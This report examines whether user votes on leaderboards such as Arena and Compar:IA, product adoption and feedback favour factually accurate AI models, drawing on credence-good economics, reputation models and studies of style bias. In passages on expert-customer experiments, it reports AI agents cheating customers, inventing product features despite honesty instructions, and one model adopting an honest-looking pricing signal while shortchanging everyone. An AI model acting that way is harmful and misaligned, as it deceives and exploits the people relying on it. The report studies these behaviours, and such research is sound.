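# Why user preference and adoption may fail to select for truthful AI models

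## How users' choices rank and select AI models

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt. Such models write the answers in chatbots like ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and several hundred of them now compete for users. No authority decides which models people should rely on, so users decide much of this themselves through the answers and products they prefer. Developers watch those choices when they decide what to build and release next. This process may favour either models whose factual claims are true or models whose answers read well.

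Users select models by three routes. Some compare two answers on a public website and vote for the one they prefer, and the site turns the votes into a ranking. Many others never vote but adopt, keep or drop a product, and those decisions add up to market share. Users also leave feedback inside a product, such as a thumbs-up on a reply, which developers can use to train later models. The routes are connected. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) points out that buyers pick models from leaderboards based on votes, and that developers train models on people's judgments of answers.

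The connections are easiest to see at Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), a public site that ranks models by users' votes. According to Arena's *How It Works*, the site shares some user feedback with developers. Arena (2026) has also built a router, Max, which uses more than five million votes to choose the model that answers each prompt, so past votes directly determine which model gets used. The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* lets developers test several variants of a model on the site before releasing any of them. The company, then called LMArena, told users that their preferences had already changed how developers train models and which ones they release. It sells evaluations to developers and so has reason to stress its influence, but the private testing alone means that votes can affect which variant is released.

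### One vote, from prompt to leaderboard

On Arena, users cast a preference vote by choosing the better of two answers to the same prompt before the site names the models. Arena (2026) counted 9,241,799 votes on 427 models in its Text Arena, the section for everyday chat, on 22 November 2026. It had reported more than 82 million votes by June across all sections, which also cover images, video and code.

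Suppose a visitor asks what year the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened. The site sends the question to two models and shows their replies side by side as Model A and Model B. Model A replies "1932", which is correct. Model B writes three graceful paragraphs about the bridge but gives the year as 1930. The visitor can ask follow-up questions before voting for Model A, Model B, a tie, or "both are bad". The site then reveals the models' names.

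Visitors to Chatbot Arena pick the better of two answers without giving a score or a reason. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), who introduced the site in *Chatbot Arena*, chose this design because it is hard to hold a large and varied public to one grading standard, while almost anyone can compare two answers. As a result, the votes don't show whether a visitor chose an answer because they liked how it was written or because they believed what it said.

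Arena discards some votes before it computes its ranking. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote counts only if the voter cast it while the models were anonymous, so votes between models that visitors picked by name do not affect the ranking. The measures in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) include a filter against conversations in which a model reveals its identity and another against users whose voting patterns look statistically anomalous. These filters guard against brand loyalty and careless clicking, but they do not test whether the winning answer was correct. Arena did not publish a ranking that includes fact-checks until July 2026, and visitors have to switch it on.

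In May 2026, Arena began to also count votes from ordinary one-to-one chats, a tenth of which it had been turning into battles between two models. Arena found that these votes were biased toward the left-hand answer and toward models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier turns. It estimates both effects and removes them from the ratings. The left-hand bias, at least, has nothing to do with the merit of an answer, and Arena could remove it because it knows where every answer appeared on the screen. It cannot correct a preference for false answers in the same way, because for most votes it has no record of which answer was true.

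A new model enters the leaderboard after its rating has stabilised, which takes at least 1,000 votes and usually more.

### How votes become ratings

To get from millions of separate votes to one list, Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model that gives every competitor a single rating and predicts each contest from the difference between two ratings. If model A has rating $R_A$ and model B has rating $R_B$, the predicted probability that A wins a vote is

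$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

Arena's software calculates the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. In its December 2023 account of the method, Arena counted a tie as half a win and half a loss. Until then it had used the Elo system from chess, which updates ratings after each game and gives recent games more weight. That suits chess players, who can improve, but a fixed version of a language model does not improve, so Arena now gives every vote the same weight. It also adjusts the ratings for the length and formatting of answers, a correction it calls style control.

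Only differences between ratings carry information. Adding 100 points to every model would change no prediction, so a rating of 1,500 means nothing by itself. The 10 and the 400 in the formula are conventions that fix the size of a point. They make the odds equal to 10 raised to the power of the gap divided by 400, and a 400-point gap therefore means odds of ten to one. The same conversion appears in *ArtifactArena* (2026), another ranking on this scale. Smaller gaps come out much closer to a coin toss:

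| Rating gap | Odds for the higher-rated model | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 1.06 to 1 | 51.4% |
| 25 points | 1.15 to 1 | 53.6% |
| 100 points | 1.78 to 1 | 64.0% |
| 400 points | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |

Gaps near the top of the Text Arena are small. On 22 November the leading model was 7 points above the second and 34 above the fifteenth, so it would be expected to win about 51 of 100 votes against the second and 55 of 100 against the fifteenth. Differences this small are hard to measure. With 1,000 votes on a single pair, the standard error of the winner's share is about 1.6 percentage points, which is more than a 10-point gap is predicted to add to an even 50% share. Arena therefore publishes a rank spread next to each rank, showing the range of places a model could hold given the uncertainty in all the ratings, and treats two models as tied if their spreads overlap.

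Giving each model a single rating is also a strong simplification. It assumes that how often A beats B and how often B beats C together determine how often A beats C. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested this on 1.8 million Arena votes and found that the assumption fails for closely related models. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, although their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard. The error matters more to a developer checking whether a new version beats the old one. It may also matter in training, because the formula behind these ratings also underlies most reward models (models trained on human preferences whose scores are then used to train another model).

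Chen and colleagues describe a vote as a comparison of two perceived qualities. The voter prefers the answer with the higher perceived quality, and rejects both if neither reaches the voter's own threshold. Perceived quality depends on the answer, the task, and how closely the voter looks. A false date lowers it only if the voter notices or suspects that the date is false.

Voters do not seem to have become better at choosing between AI models as they gained experience with them. Chen and colleagues studied 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. The share of "both are bad" verdicts on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, but in 2024 the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. People had become harder to please, but this did not change how they sorted the models, which is what a ranking depends on.

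### Truth, honesty and related terms

Factuality is the degree to which the checkable claims in a model's answer are true. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) counts a claim as factual if it is true according to verifiable information from credible sources on the internet. Not every sentence makes a checkable claim. In one of Arena's examples, a statement of the US president's age is checkable, but a statement that the president is doing a good job is not.

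A hallucination is false or unsupported content that a model presents as fact, such as the year 1930 in Model B's answer. A model abstains when it declines to answer or says that it does not know. A model that abstained on every question would never state a falsehood but would be useless, so a measure of factuality needs an explicit rule for abstention, and the rule varies between tests.

Calibration is the match between how confident a model sounds and how often it is right. Nine in ten of the claims that a well-calibrated model states with 90% confidence are true. Calibration is separate from factuality. A model that gets 30 claims in 100 wrong has poor factuality, but if it marks those 30 as doubtful, the reader knows which ones to look up. If it states all 100 equally confidently, the reader must either check them all or risk believing the false ones.

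Truthfulness also differs from honesty. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, call an AI system truthful if what it states is true, and honest if it believes what it states, though "belief" may not be the right word for a machine. If Model B had learned the wrong year from its training text, its answer would be honest but false. Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness as a standard partly because a system under pressure to be honest has an incentive to come to believe false statements that earn a reward.

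The main question about users' choices is whether they favour models that say true things, rather than models that say what they believe. A visitor who repeats a wrong year given by a model is wrong whatever went on inside the model, and a voter comparing two answers on a screen cannot see what either model believes. False answers can also cause harm without anyone intending to deceive. Evans and colleagues warned that training on empirical feedback, such as clicks on headlines, could produce falsehoods optimised for their effect, perhaps without the developers' knowledge. Selection by users is a process of this general type, in which whatever users reward becomes more common even if nobody intends it.

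### What selection for truth would require

This report tests the claim that users' free choices favour factual models. If this is true, a model whose statements are more often true will, other things being equal, win more votes and users, and developers will train later models to resemble it.

*ChatGPT as the Marketplace of Ideas* (2024) describes the old argument for free speech in which truth and error compete for acceptance, consumers of information judge between them, and truth, under certain conditions, wins the largest market share. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) gives a mathematical version for AI models, in which a user consults several models whose aims differ from hers in different ways. Competition among them can serve her about as well as a perfectly aligned model would, provided that a weighted mix of the models' aims, with no negative weights, comes close to her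 own. This is the best theoretical case for optimism, but it relies on the demanding assumptions that the user makes the best possible use of the models and draws correct conclusions from their answers.

Ordinary users' choices select for truthful models only if users notice errors, those errors outweigh everything else they like or dislike about an answer, and their choices affect which models spread.

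A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the effect of false claims on a ranking can shrink when few voters act on them. Suppose that two models write equally attractive answers, but that in 20 of every 100 battles only Model B's answer contains a false claim, and that there are no battles where only Model A's does. If every voter noticed the false claims and voted accordingly, A would win those 20 battles and half of the other 80, giving it a 60% win rate and a lead of about 70 points. Now suppose that only 30% of voters notice, and that half of these let the error decide their vote. The false claims then decide only 3 of every 100 battles, so A wins 51.5% and leads by about 10 points, even though the difference in factuality is the same.

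Each of the three conditions can fail while the other two hold. The visitor who asks when the bridge opened may care a great deal about getting the right year but presumably does not already know it. An engineer may notice a wrong date in a long answer and still prefer that answer because the rest of it solved the problem. A user who notices errors and minds them may have little effect on which models spread if an employer has already chosen the software.

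These failures would make selection indifferent to truth. Users' choices would push models toward falsehood only if some trait that wins users over also made errors more likely. Arena offers a possible example, since a long answer full of facts can look thorough and win the vote, but each added fact is another chance to be wrong.

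## Why using a model does not reveal its errors

A user who never learns that an answer was wrong cannot hold the error against the model. Economists studied this problem long before chatbots, and they classify goods by when the buyer learns a product's quality.

### Search, experience and credence goods

Phillip Nelson (1970) distinguished search goods, which buyers can judge before paying, from experience goods, whose quality buyers learn only through use. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of a search good and wine as an example of an experience good. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot fully judge even after use. Car repair is a typical case, because a customer whose car runs again still doesn't know whether it needed three new parts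 or one. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) points out that this worry remains after the customer has paid.

Chatbot answers also differ in how easily users can discover errors by acting on them. Imagine a tenant who asks for a short program, a place to have dinner, and the notice a landlord must give before ending a lease. A program with a syntax error fails as soon as the tenant runs it, and the tenant will discover a bad restaurant recommendation that evening. But if the chatbot gives the notice period as 60 days when the law requires 90, the tenant may move out on day 60 and never learn of the mistake. Medical advice can be even harder to judge by its results, since most people who take a useless remedy for a cold get better anyway.

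Most answers mix these qualities. A program written by a model may run and still have a security hole that its owner discovers a year later, or never. According to *AI as a Credence Good* (2026), a preprint that models competition between AI providers, users can usually observe an AI product's price, interface and response time, but can observe its reliability and risk of hallucination only imperfectly, even after use. Someone choosing between two chatbots can therefore easily compare their speed and layout but can hardly compare how often they are wrong.

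Whether users notice an error also depends on what they already know. A housing lawyer would spot the wrong notice period at once, and the tenant could have looked it up in a few minutes. Many claims in chatbot answers are easy to check individually. But people often ask a chatbot to avoid looking things up, and checking every claim could take more time than the chatbot saves. The answers are therefore credence goods in practice, even though users could in principle check them. Making claims easier to check would let users judge more of what they read.

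Preference votes can also come too early to reflect an error. Visitors to Arena can vote as soon as both answers appear. They can run a program before voting, but they won't have eaten at a recommended restaurant. An error that would eventually make a subscriber cancel can therefore leave the chatbot's vote share unchanged.

### How undetected errors can reverse a ranking

An invented example shows how strongly users' votes depend on the share of errors they detect. Two models write answers that contain five factual claims each. Model A gets 8% of its claims wrong and model B 15%, but B has the more attractive style. Errors occur independently. A user who detects an error in only one of the two answers votes for the other. Users who detect errors in both answers or in neither vote on style, and B wins 55% of those votes.

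Let users detect 10% of errors. Each of A's claims then has a chance of 0.08 × 0.10 = 0.008 of being an error that the user detects. The chance that the user detects at least one error among A's five claims is 1 − 0.992⁵, or 3.9%. For B the same calculation gives 1 − 0.985⁵, or 7.3%. The user detects an error only in B's answer in 0.073 × 0.961 = 7.0% of battles, and only in A's answer in 0.039 × 0.927 = 3.6%. Style decides the other 89.4%, of which A wins 45%:

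$$P(A \text{ wins}) = 0.070 + 0.45 \times 0.894 = 0.472$$

So A loses to a model that makes almost twice as many false claims. If users detect 80% of errors, A wins 57%.

| Share of errors detected | Error detected only in B | Error detected only in A | Style decides | A's share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 45.0% |
| 10% | 7.0% | 3.6% | 89.4% | 47.2% |
| 25% | 15.7% | 7.9% | 76.3% | 50.1% |
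| 80% | 33.9% | 14.9% | 51.2% | 57.0% |
| 100% | 36.7% | 15.1% | 48.2% | 58.4% |

On Arena's rating scale, B leads by about 19 points when users detect 10% of errors, the two models tie when users detect roughly a quarter, and A leads by about 49 points when they detect 80%. Even if users detected every error, A would win only 58% of battles, because in nearly half of them both answers contain an error or neither does.

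The example assumes that users detect the same share of each model's errors, which favors A if B's style is also vaguer. Suppose A gives exact figures and links, so users detect 80% of its errors but only 40% of B's. A's share of the votes then falls to 46%, and A would lose partly because its claims are easy to check.

A user who checked every claim could work out which of two models makes fewer errors, but only slowly. Telling an 8% error rate from a 15% one takes about 320 checked claims, or 64 answers, from each model by the usual statistical standard (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real difference). A user who detects only one error in ten would need about 3,600 claims from each. Few people keep such a tally, and a developer may well replace the model before they finish. Fact-checkers can measure the share of false claims directly, as Arena now does, but an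 ordinary user has no comparable record.

### The lemons argument

If buyers cannot see quality, sellers have less reason to supply it. Akerlof (1970) worked this out for used cars in *The Market for "Lemons"* ("lemon" is American slang for a bad car). Owners know whether their car is good, but buyers don't, so good and bad cars must sell at the same price. That price reflects the average car, so it is too low for owners of good cars, who keep them. The average quality of cars on sale then falls, and buyers offer less, which drives out the owners of the next-best cars.

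In Akerlof's numerical version, the process ends with no trade. Cars range evenly in quality from 0 to 2, an owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times that. Every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so every car should change hands. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars with a quality of 1 or less will sell. The average quality on offer is then 0.5, which a buyer values at 0.75, less than the price. If the price drops to 0.6, the average quality falls to 0.3, which a buyer values at only 0.45. Whatever the price, buyers value the average car on offer at less than that.

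Chatbots have not lost their buyers, likely in part because an unreliable chatbot is still useful for tasks where users can spot its mistakes. Akerlof's point about the reward for quality is more relevant here. He argued that when buyers judge a product by the market average, the benefit of good quality goes mainly to sellers as a group, while the individual seller bears the cost. A developer that spends months reducing its chatbot's false claims may improve the public's opinion of chatbots in general, which also benefits its rivals.

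The car analogy needs two changes. A car owner can only sell the car or keep it, whereas an AI developer chooses how good to make its model. Users also know which chatbot they are using, so they can judge that chatbot as well as the market as a whole. *AI as a Credence Good* includes the first change by having two firms each choose between a low-quality and a high-quality AI. The high-quality AI makes fewer errors but is slower and costs more to run. Choosing it can put a firm at a disadvantage because users notice a slow answer immediately but may never notice a false one.

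### An experiment with good and bad AI systems

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, tested how people behave in such a market. They presented the experiment at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. All 330 participants made ten decisions in each of three tasks: judging whether a photograph showed skin cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. They could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. They learned immediately whether the decision was correct, and earned 30 coins if it was.

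Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, and the researchers did not tell participants how many. They replaced all ten systems after every round but kept the proportion of bad ones fixed, so participants could learn about the market as a whole but could not find one good system and stay with it.

The groups also differed in what they could see. Participants with no disclosure saw only the systems' names. Those with partial disclosure also saw whether each system's accuracy was labeled high or low. Every good system had a high label, but so did a third of the bad ones, as might happen with a system that does well on a public test and badly in use. A low label therefore proved that a system was bad, while a high label only made it more likely that the system was good. One more group, in the market with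 nine bad systems, had full disclosure. These participants also saw a label for data quality, and the two labels together identified the good system with certainty.

These figures determine how often a sensible participant could expect a correct answer:

| Bad systems in ten | Picking any system at random | Picking at random among high labels |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.5% | 80.6% |
| 6 | 45.0% | 65.0% |
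| 9 | 22.5% | 33.8% |

The researchers expected, based on earlier studies, that participants would be right about 55% of the time on their own. At that accuracy, most people without labels should have delegated when three systems were bad and relied on themselves otherwise. Accuracy labels made delegation worthwhile with six bad systems as well, but not with nine.

Participants without labels learned little of this. They delegated somewhat less when more systems were bad, and their choices improved only slightly over the rounds. Erlei and colleagues also asked them repeatedly how many of the ten systems were bad. Their guesses were too high when the true number was three and too low when it was six or nine, and did not improve significantly with experience.

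Partial disclosure helped by changing which systems people chose, but it did not change how often they delegated. Participants with labels earned 36 more coins per ten-round task than those without when three systems were bad, and 24 more when six were. That is roughly one extra correct decision in ten. With nine bad systems, the gain was 8 coins, too small to distinguish from chance.

Full disclosure had a much larger effect, about 91 coins per task compared with no disclosure. Participants who received it almost always picked the good system when they delegated. But they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, even though a system that was right 90% of the time was available. This cost them 147 coins on average, or about five correct decisions out of 30. The researchers suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as reasons, but they did not test which of these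 was responsible.

The failure to learn matters more for the choice between models than the reluctance to delegate. Participants found out after every decision whether it was correct, which the tenant with the wrong notice period never does, and the gap between 90% and 15% accuracy is very large. Both should have made learning easier for them than for a chatbot user, although a chatbot user can return to the same product for months. The experiment therefore shows that people are poor at learning how common bad systems are, but not how well they would learn about one system they kept using. An earlier experiment by Jan Biermann, John Horton and Johannes Walter, cited by Erlei and colleagues, is more relevant to that question. Its participants struggled to judge the quality of an algorithm's predictions both before and after using them, and explanations could make the problem worse.

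### Reputation and repeat purchase

Akerlof listed several institutions that help markets cope with hidden quality, including brand names, which let disappointed customers retaliate by buying less in future. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) asked when the threat of lost sales is strong enough to keep a firm honest without the courts.

Their answer compares two streams of profit. A firm that keeps its promise of high quality earns $h$ in every period. If it secretly supplies low quality at the same price, it earns a larger profit $g$ once, and then loses its customers for good. With an interest rate $r$ per period, honesty pays if

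$$\frac{g}{h} < \frac{1+r}{r}$$

At an interest rate of 5%, cheating for one period is worthwhile only if it brings in more than 21 times the honest profit. The condition also explains why a firm will maintain quality only if its price is above cost. Under perfect competition $h$ is zero, so a firm has no future profit to lose and will always cheat. Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, likewise found that high-quality goods must sell at a premium, which repays the seller for building a reputation.

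An AI developer would be "cheating" in this sense, even without lying, if it cut back on testing and released a model that was less accurate than its users believed.

The difficulty lies in an assumption that Klein and Leffler state openly: if a firm cheats one customer, every customer knows by the next period. Suppose instead that the market discovers the low quality with probability $d$ in each period, and that the firm goes on earning $g$ until then. The condition for honesty becomes

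$$\frac{g}{h} < 1 + \frac{d}{r}$$

With certain discovery ($d = 1$) and 5% interest, the limit is 21, as before. With a 10% chance of discovery per period it drops to 3, and with a 1% chance to 1.2, so a firm would gain by cheating if that raised its profit by more than 20%. A reputation for accuracy can therefore discipline a developer, but only weakly when cheating is unlikely to be discovered, as is the case with credence goods.

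Delay also weakens the effect of reputation. Shapiro (1982) showed in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* that reputation works imperfectly because it rewards high quality only after a lag. A developer that replaces its models often may retire one before users notice its faults, although those faults can still damage the developer's brand.

Some experiments have tested how well reputation works when an expert knows more than the customer. In a standard laboratory game, four customers each have a big or a small problem and don't know which. Each can go to one of four experts or stay away and keep a small sum. An expert can apply a cheap treatment that solves only small problems or an expensive one that solves both. Experts can cheat by applying the cheap treatment to a big problem, applying the expensive one needlessly, or charging for work they didn't do. *LLM-Agent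 Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) compares human results collected by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter with games in which OpenAI's GPT-5.1 played every role. When human customers could recognise the experts they had dealt with before, the share of big problems that got the cheap treatment fell from 73% to 64%. The improvement was modest even though customers could see from their earnings when a problem remained unsolved.

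Reputation helped customers even less when the players were AI models. GPT-5.1 experts instructed to maximise their own earnings almost always cheated over 16 rounds, whether or not customers could recognise them. The AI customers chose mainly by price and kept coming back. When experts were recognisable, the four customers in a market earned $55 between them on average, but they would have earned $102 by staying out of the market. This simulation used only one model and provides little evidence about human users, but it gives reason to doubt that AI agents will choose accurate services on their owners' behalf.

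A platform could also keep track of reputations itself. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, designed such a system in July 2026 for simulated online shops run by language models. Under strong competition the models kept inventing product features, even with an instruction to be honest. The platform cannot check the features and sees only complaints, some of them from satisfied buyers who complain by mistake. It lowers a seller's reputation, and with it the seller's sales, by

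$$k\,(1 + \lambda s)\,\max(0,\; C - \tau)$$

where $C$ is the complaint rate, $s$ the seller's current reputation, $k$ the base severity and $\tau$ a threshold slightly above the rate of mistaken complaints. The threshold protects honest sellers, who kept all their sales under this rule and 91% under a flat penalty. The term $\lambda s$ makes the penalty harsher for trusted sellers, because buyers scrutinise them less.

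The attraction of this design is that nobody needs to know the truth about any product. It does need misled buyers to complain more often than satisfied ones, and Yang and colleagues worked out how badly it fares as that difference shrinks. If 5% of satisfied buyers complain and the threshold is 7.5%, a calculating seller can invent a share $f$ of its added claims without any penalty:

$$f = \frac{0.025}{p - 0.05}$$

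Here $p$ is the share of misled buyers who complain. If $p$ is 30%, the seller gets away with inventing a tenth of its added claims. If $p$ is 10%, it gets away with inventing half, and at 7.5% every added claim can be false. A buyer whose "waterproof" jacket leaks will probably complain, but one whose "organic" cotton is ordinary cotton has no reason to. A chatbot company that counted thumbs-down clicks would likewise miss false legal and medical claims that users didn't recognize as false. It would also have to allow for users who click thumbs-down on true answers they dislike.

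### Disclosure and certification

Users who cannot discover a model's accuracy for themselves may not learn it from the developer either. According to the evidence that Erlei and colleagues review, sellers in practice publish favourable facts and delay, bury or complicate the rest. An AI developer can do this by advertising the tests on which its model does best. Economic theory gives a reason to expect fuller disclosure if sellers can prove their quality at little expense and buyers believe the proof. The best seller then gains by proving its quality, the next best gains by doing the same, and eventually buyers assume that any seller offering no proof has a poor product.

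Compulsory or independent disclosure has a better record. Restaurant hygiene grades improved kitchen practices and led customers to choose cleaner restaurants. Public report cards on health care providers also changed patients' choices, but they gave providers a reason to avoid the sickest patients. Most of this evidence comes from experience goods that are fairly simple to regulate, but a factuality score for a chatbot would have to cover questions on almost every subject.

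The CHI experiment is encouraging because even an incomplete label helped people avoid bad systems. But the participants could trust the labels completely, and no good system had a low label. Real test scores are less clear-cut. A model may be accurate about history but unreliable about drug doses, and a user cannot see that difference in one overall score.

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) used the same game of experts and customers and found that a different kind of disclosure worked well. Human experts could hand their decisions to a language model and choose its objective, such as maximising their own income or the joint income of expert and customer. When customers could see the objective, experts who chose joint income attracted far more business than selfish ones, and the market became more efficient. When the objective was hidden, the gain disappeared. The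 AI expert in this game always diagnosed the problem correctly, so a good objective was enough to produce good service, but a chatbot with a good objective can still give the tenant the wrong notice period.

Erlei also found that experts can adopt a signal of honesty without being honest. In one version of the game, customers could see which treatment they had received, and experts could charge only for that treatment. An expert who earns the same margin on both treatments then has no reason to cheat, so equal margins look trustworthy. The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given data from earlier human games and told to maximise the expert's income, set equal margins. Two-thirds of the human customers went to it, the same share as went to human experts. It gave all of these customers the cheap treatment.

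Certification is meant to prevent this by having a trusted third party confirm quality. Akerlof counted the licensing of doctors and lawyers among such institutions. Certification works only on buyers who understand the certificate, which is the main point of *AI as a Credence Good*. In its model, a high-quality firm can buy a truthful certificate, but only some users can interpret it. Suppose, to use invented figures, that better accuracy and a certificate together cost a firm $3 million a year, and that each of its million users would pay $10 a year more for an AI they knew was accurate. If 20% of users understand the certificate, the extra revenue is $2 million a year and the firm is better off not making the investment. If 40% understand it, the extra revenue is $4 million and the investment is profitable.

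The preprint derives conditions under which the only stable outcome is for both firms to offer low quality, even though users and firms together would be better off if one firm offered high quality. It is a theoretical sketch with no data on real users or developers, so it cannot show that the AI market is in this situation. It does give a reason to standardise certificates, which would enable more users to reward accuracy. A minimum quality standard does not depend on users' understanding, but the preprint describes it as blunt.

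### Liability

Liability, a rule that experts must solve the customer's problem, had the clearest effect in the experiments. In the game with human customers, Erlei found that 66% approached a human expert when there were no rules, but only 44% to 50% approached an AI expert. They were right to be wary, because the AI expert, again instructed to maximise its side's income, gave everyone the cheap treatment. Under liability, about 78% of customers approached an expert, whether human or AI. Erlei and Meub saw the same among AI players in single-round games. Every customer took part under liability, while almost none did without rules unless the experts were instructed to maximise joint income. Liability got customers' problems solved but did not make experts fully honest, since many AI experts still charged the higher price for the cheap treatment.

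The game makes liability look easier to enforce than it is, because the software prevented experts from leaving a problem unsolved. Outside the laboratory, somebody has to discover the error, prove that it caused harm and show that the developer is responsible. Erlei notes that such rules are hard to enforce in markets for expert services, as do Erlei and Meub. A tenant who never finds out about the missing 30 days will not sue. Still, liability depends less on widespread detection than votes and reputation do. In the two-model example, A wins half of the votes only once users detect a quarter of all errors, but a single expensive lawsuit over one false claim could give B's developer a reason to reduce the model's other false claims.

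## What wins a vote: length, formatting, confidence and citations

The two-model example assumed that style decided many battles and that voters preferred model B's style. Arenas publish many of their votes together with the answers, so researchers can find out what voters prefer. Researchers measure how the two answers in each battle differ, for example in length or number of headings, and work out which differences correlate with winning.

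### Style control

Arena's correction for style goes back to LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a blog post by the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena. It adds a term for each style feature to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f z_f\Big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the models' ratings, in units of about 174 Arena points. The difference between the two answers in a feature $f$, such as length, is $z_f$, and $\gamma_f$ is that feature's coefficient. Without the sum, this is the ordinary rating formula, written on a different scale.

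LMSYS used four features: length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and the numbers of headings, list items and bold passages. For each feature, it divided the difference between the two answers by their total, so a gap of 20 tokens counts as large between answers of 20 and 40 tokens but very small between answers of 500 and 520. It then rescaled the result so that $z_f = 1$ means a difference of one standard deviation.

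The software estimates the models' ratings and the coefficients for length and formatting together, by maximum likelihood. It can separate a model's rating from the effect of length because the same model writes the longer answer in some battles and the shorter one in others. If models do better when they write the longer answer, length gets a positive coefficient. The ratings then predict how models would do if their answers had the same length and formatting.

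In 2024 the coefficient for length was 0.249, so an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival had $e^{0.249} = 1.28$ times the odds of winning. Between equally rated models, its chance of winning was 56% instead of 50%, the same advantage as a lead of 43 rating points. Fewer than 43 points separated the top fifteen models in the Text Arena in November 2026. Lists, headings and bold text had coefficients of 0.031 or less. When LMSYS left length out, these rose to between 0.044 and 0.111, because longer answers usually have more formatting.

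Style control moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Chen, Chiang and colleagues later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. But it can remove only the effects of features that someone has measured, and these do not include whether an answer is false.

### Bold text and varied vocabulary

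Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government, works much like Arena. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 of its votes, all on conversations in French and all with a clear winner. They reconstructed the text that was on the screen at the moment of each vote and measured 13 features of it. The table shows how much a difference of one standard deviation changed the odds of winning:

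| Feature | Tested alone | With other formatting features | With length and language features too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| List items | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | | | +16.8% |

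The estimates for most features shrink from left to right because the features tend to occur together, so the estimate for a feature tested alone also reflects the others that usually accompany it. Lists have almost no association with winning once the calculation includes length and language, whereas bold text keeps a clear one. An 11% increase in the odds is modest, though. Between two equally rated models, it means winning 52.6 votes in 100 instead of 50.

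Vocabulary variety is the average share of different words in each 50-word stretch of an answer. Its association with winning was the largest positive one in the full analysis and had almost nothing to do with length. Answers that use more technical terms or cover more specific points also repeat fewer words, so the association does not necessarily mean that voters like elegant prose.

Bold text mattered much less in longer conversations. In the full analysis, it raised the odds of winning by 15.8% when the user had sent only one message before voting, as in about 89% of votes, but by 3.1% when the user had sent several. The association between vocabulary variety and winning barely weakened. Someone who has watched two models follow instructions and respond to corrections may need visual cues less. But users choose whether to continue, so those who do may differ from the rest in other ways.

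The association with bold text was positive in every subject area, including several where users can rarely check an answer by acting on it. In an analysis of formatting alone, the association was 43.9% for law and 36.0% for health, compared with 22.3% overall. The estimates for individual subjects are too uncertain to show that voters rely more on formatting when they know less, but there is no sign in them that voters ignore formatting when the stakes are high.

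Adjusting for all these features moved 36 of 116 models by ten places or more. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 48 places, and the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43. On Compar:IA's live ranking in July 2026, switching on the site's own style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first.

Zilinskas and colleagues checked whether the adjusted rankings agreed better than the raw ranking with tests that involve no voting, and found that they did not. For the 38 models that also appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, the correlation was 0.717 with the raw ranking, 0.703 after adjustment for formatting, and 0.635 after adjustment for everything. The formatting-adjusted ranking also correlated slightly less than the raw ranking with all six other tests, although none of the seven differences between the two rankings was statistically reliable.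 GPT-5.3 was not among the models in the Epoch comparison, so GPT-5.3's rise after adjustment remains untested. All these tests measure capability, for instance in mathematics and programming, and a model can do well on them and still invent facts in everyday answers.

### Length as a bias and as a merit

Voters who prefer a longer answer may be making a sensible choice. A tenant who asks how much notice a landlord must give, for example, is better off with an answer that also covers the exceptions. LMSYS made the same point about its own method, noting that a worked explanation makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. Formatting can help readers too. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies in which headings, emphasis and similar cues improved learning on average. The votes could reflect a mere bias toward length, which style control removes, or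 they could reflect better models writing fuller and clearer answers, in which case style control removes part of what makes those models better.

Among shorter answers on Compar:IA, a one-standard-deviation difference in length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning, compared with only 6.3% among longer answers. This supports the idea that voters partly treat length as a sign of completeness, because voters who simply liked length would presumably keep rewarding it even after an answer was complete.

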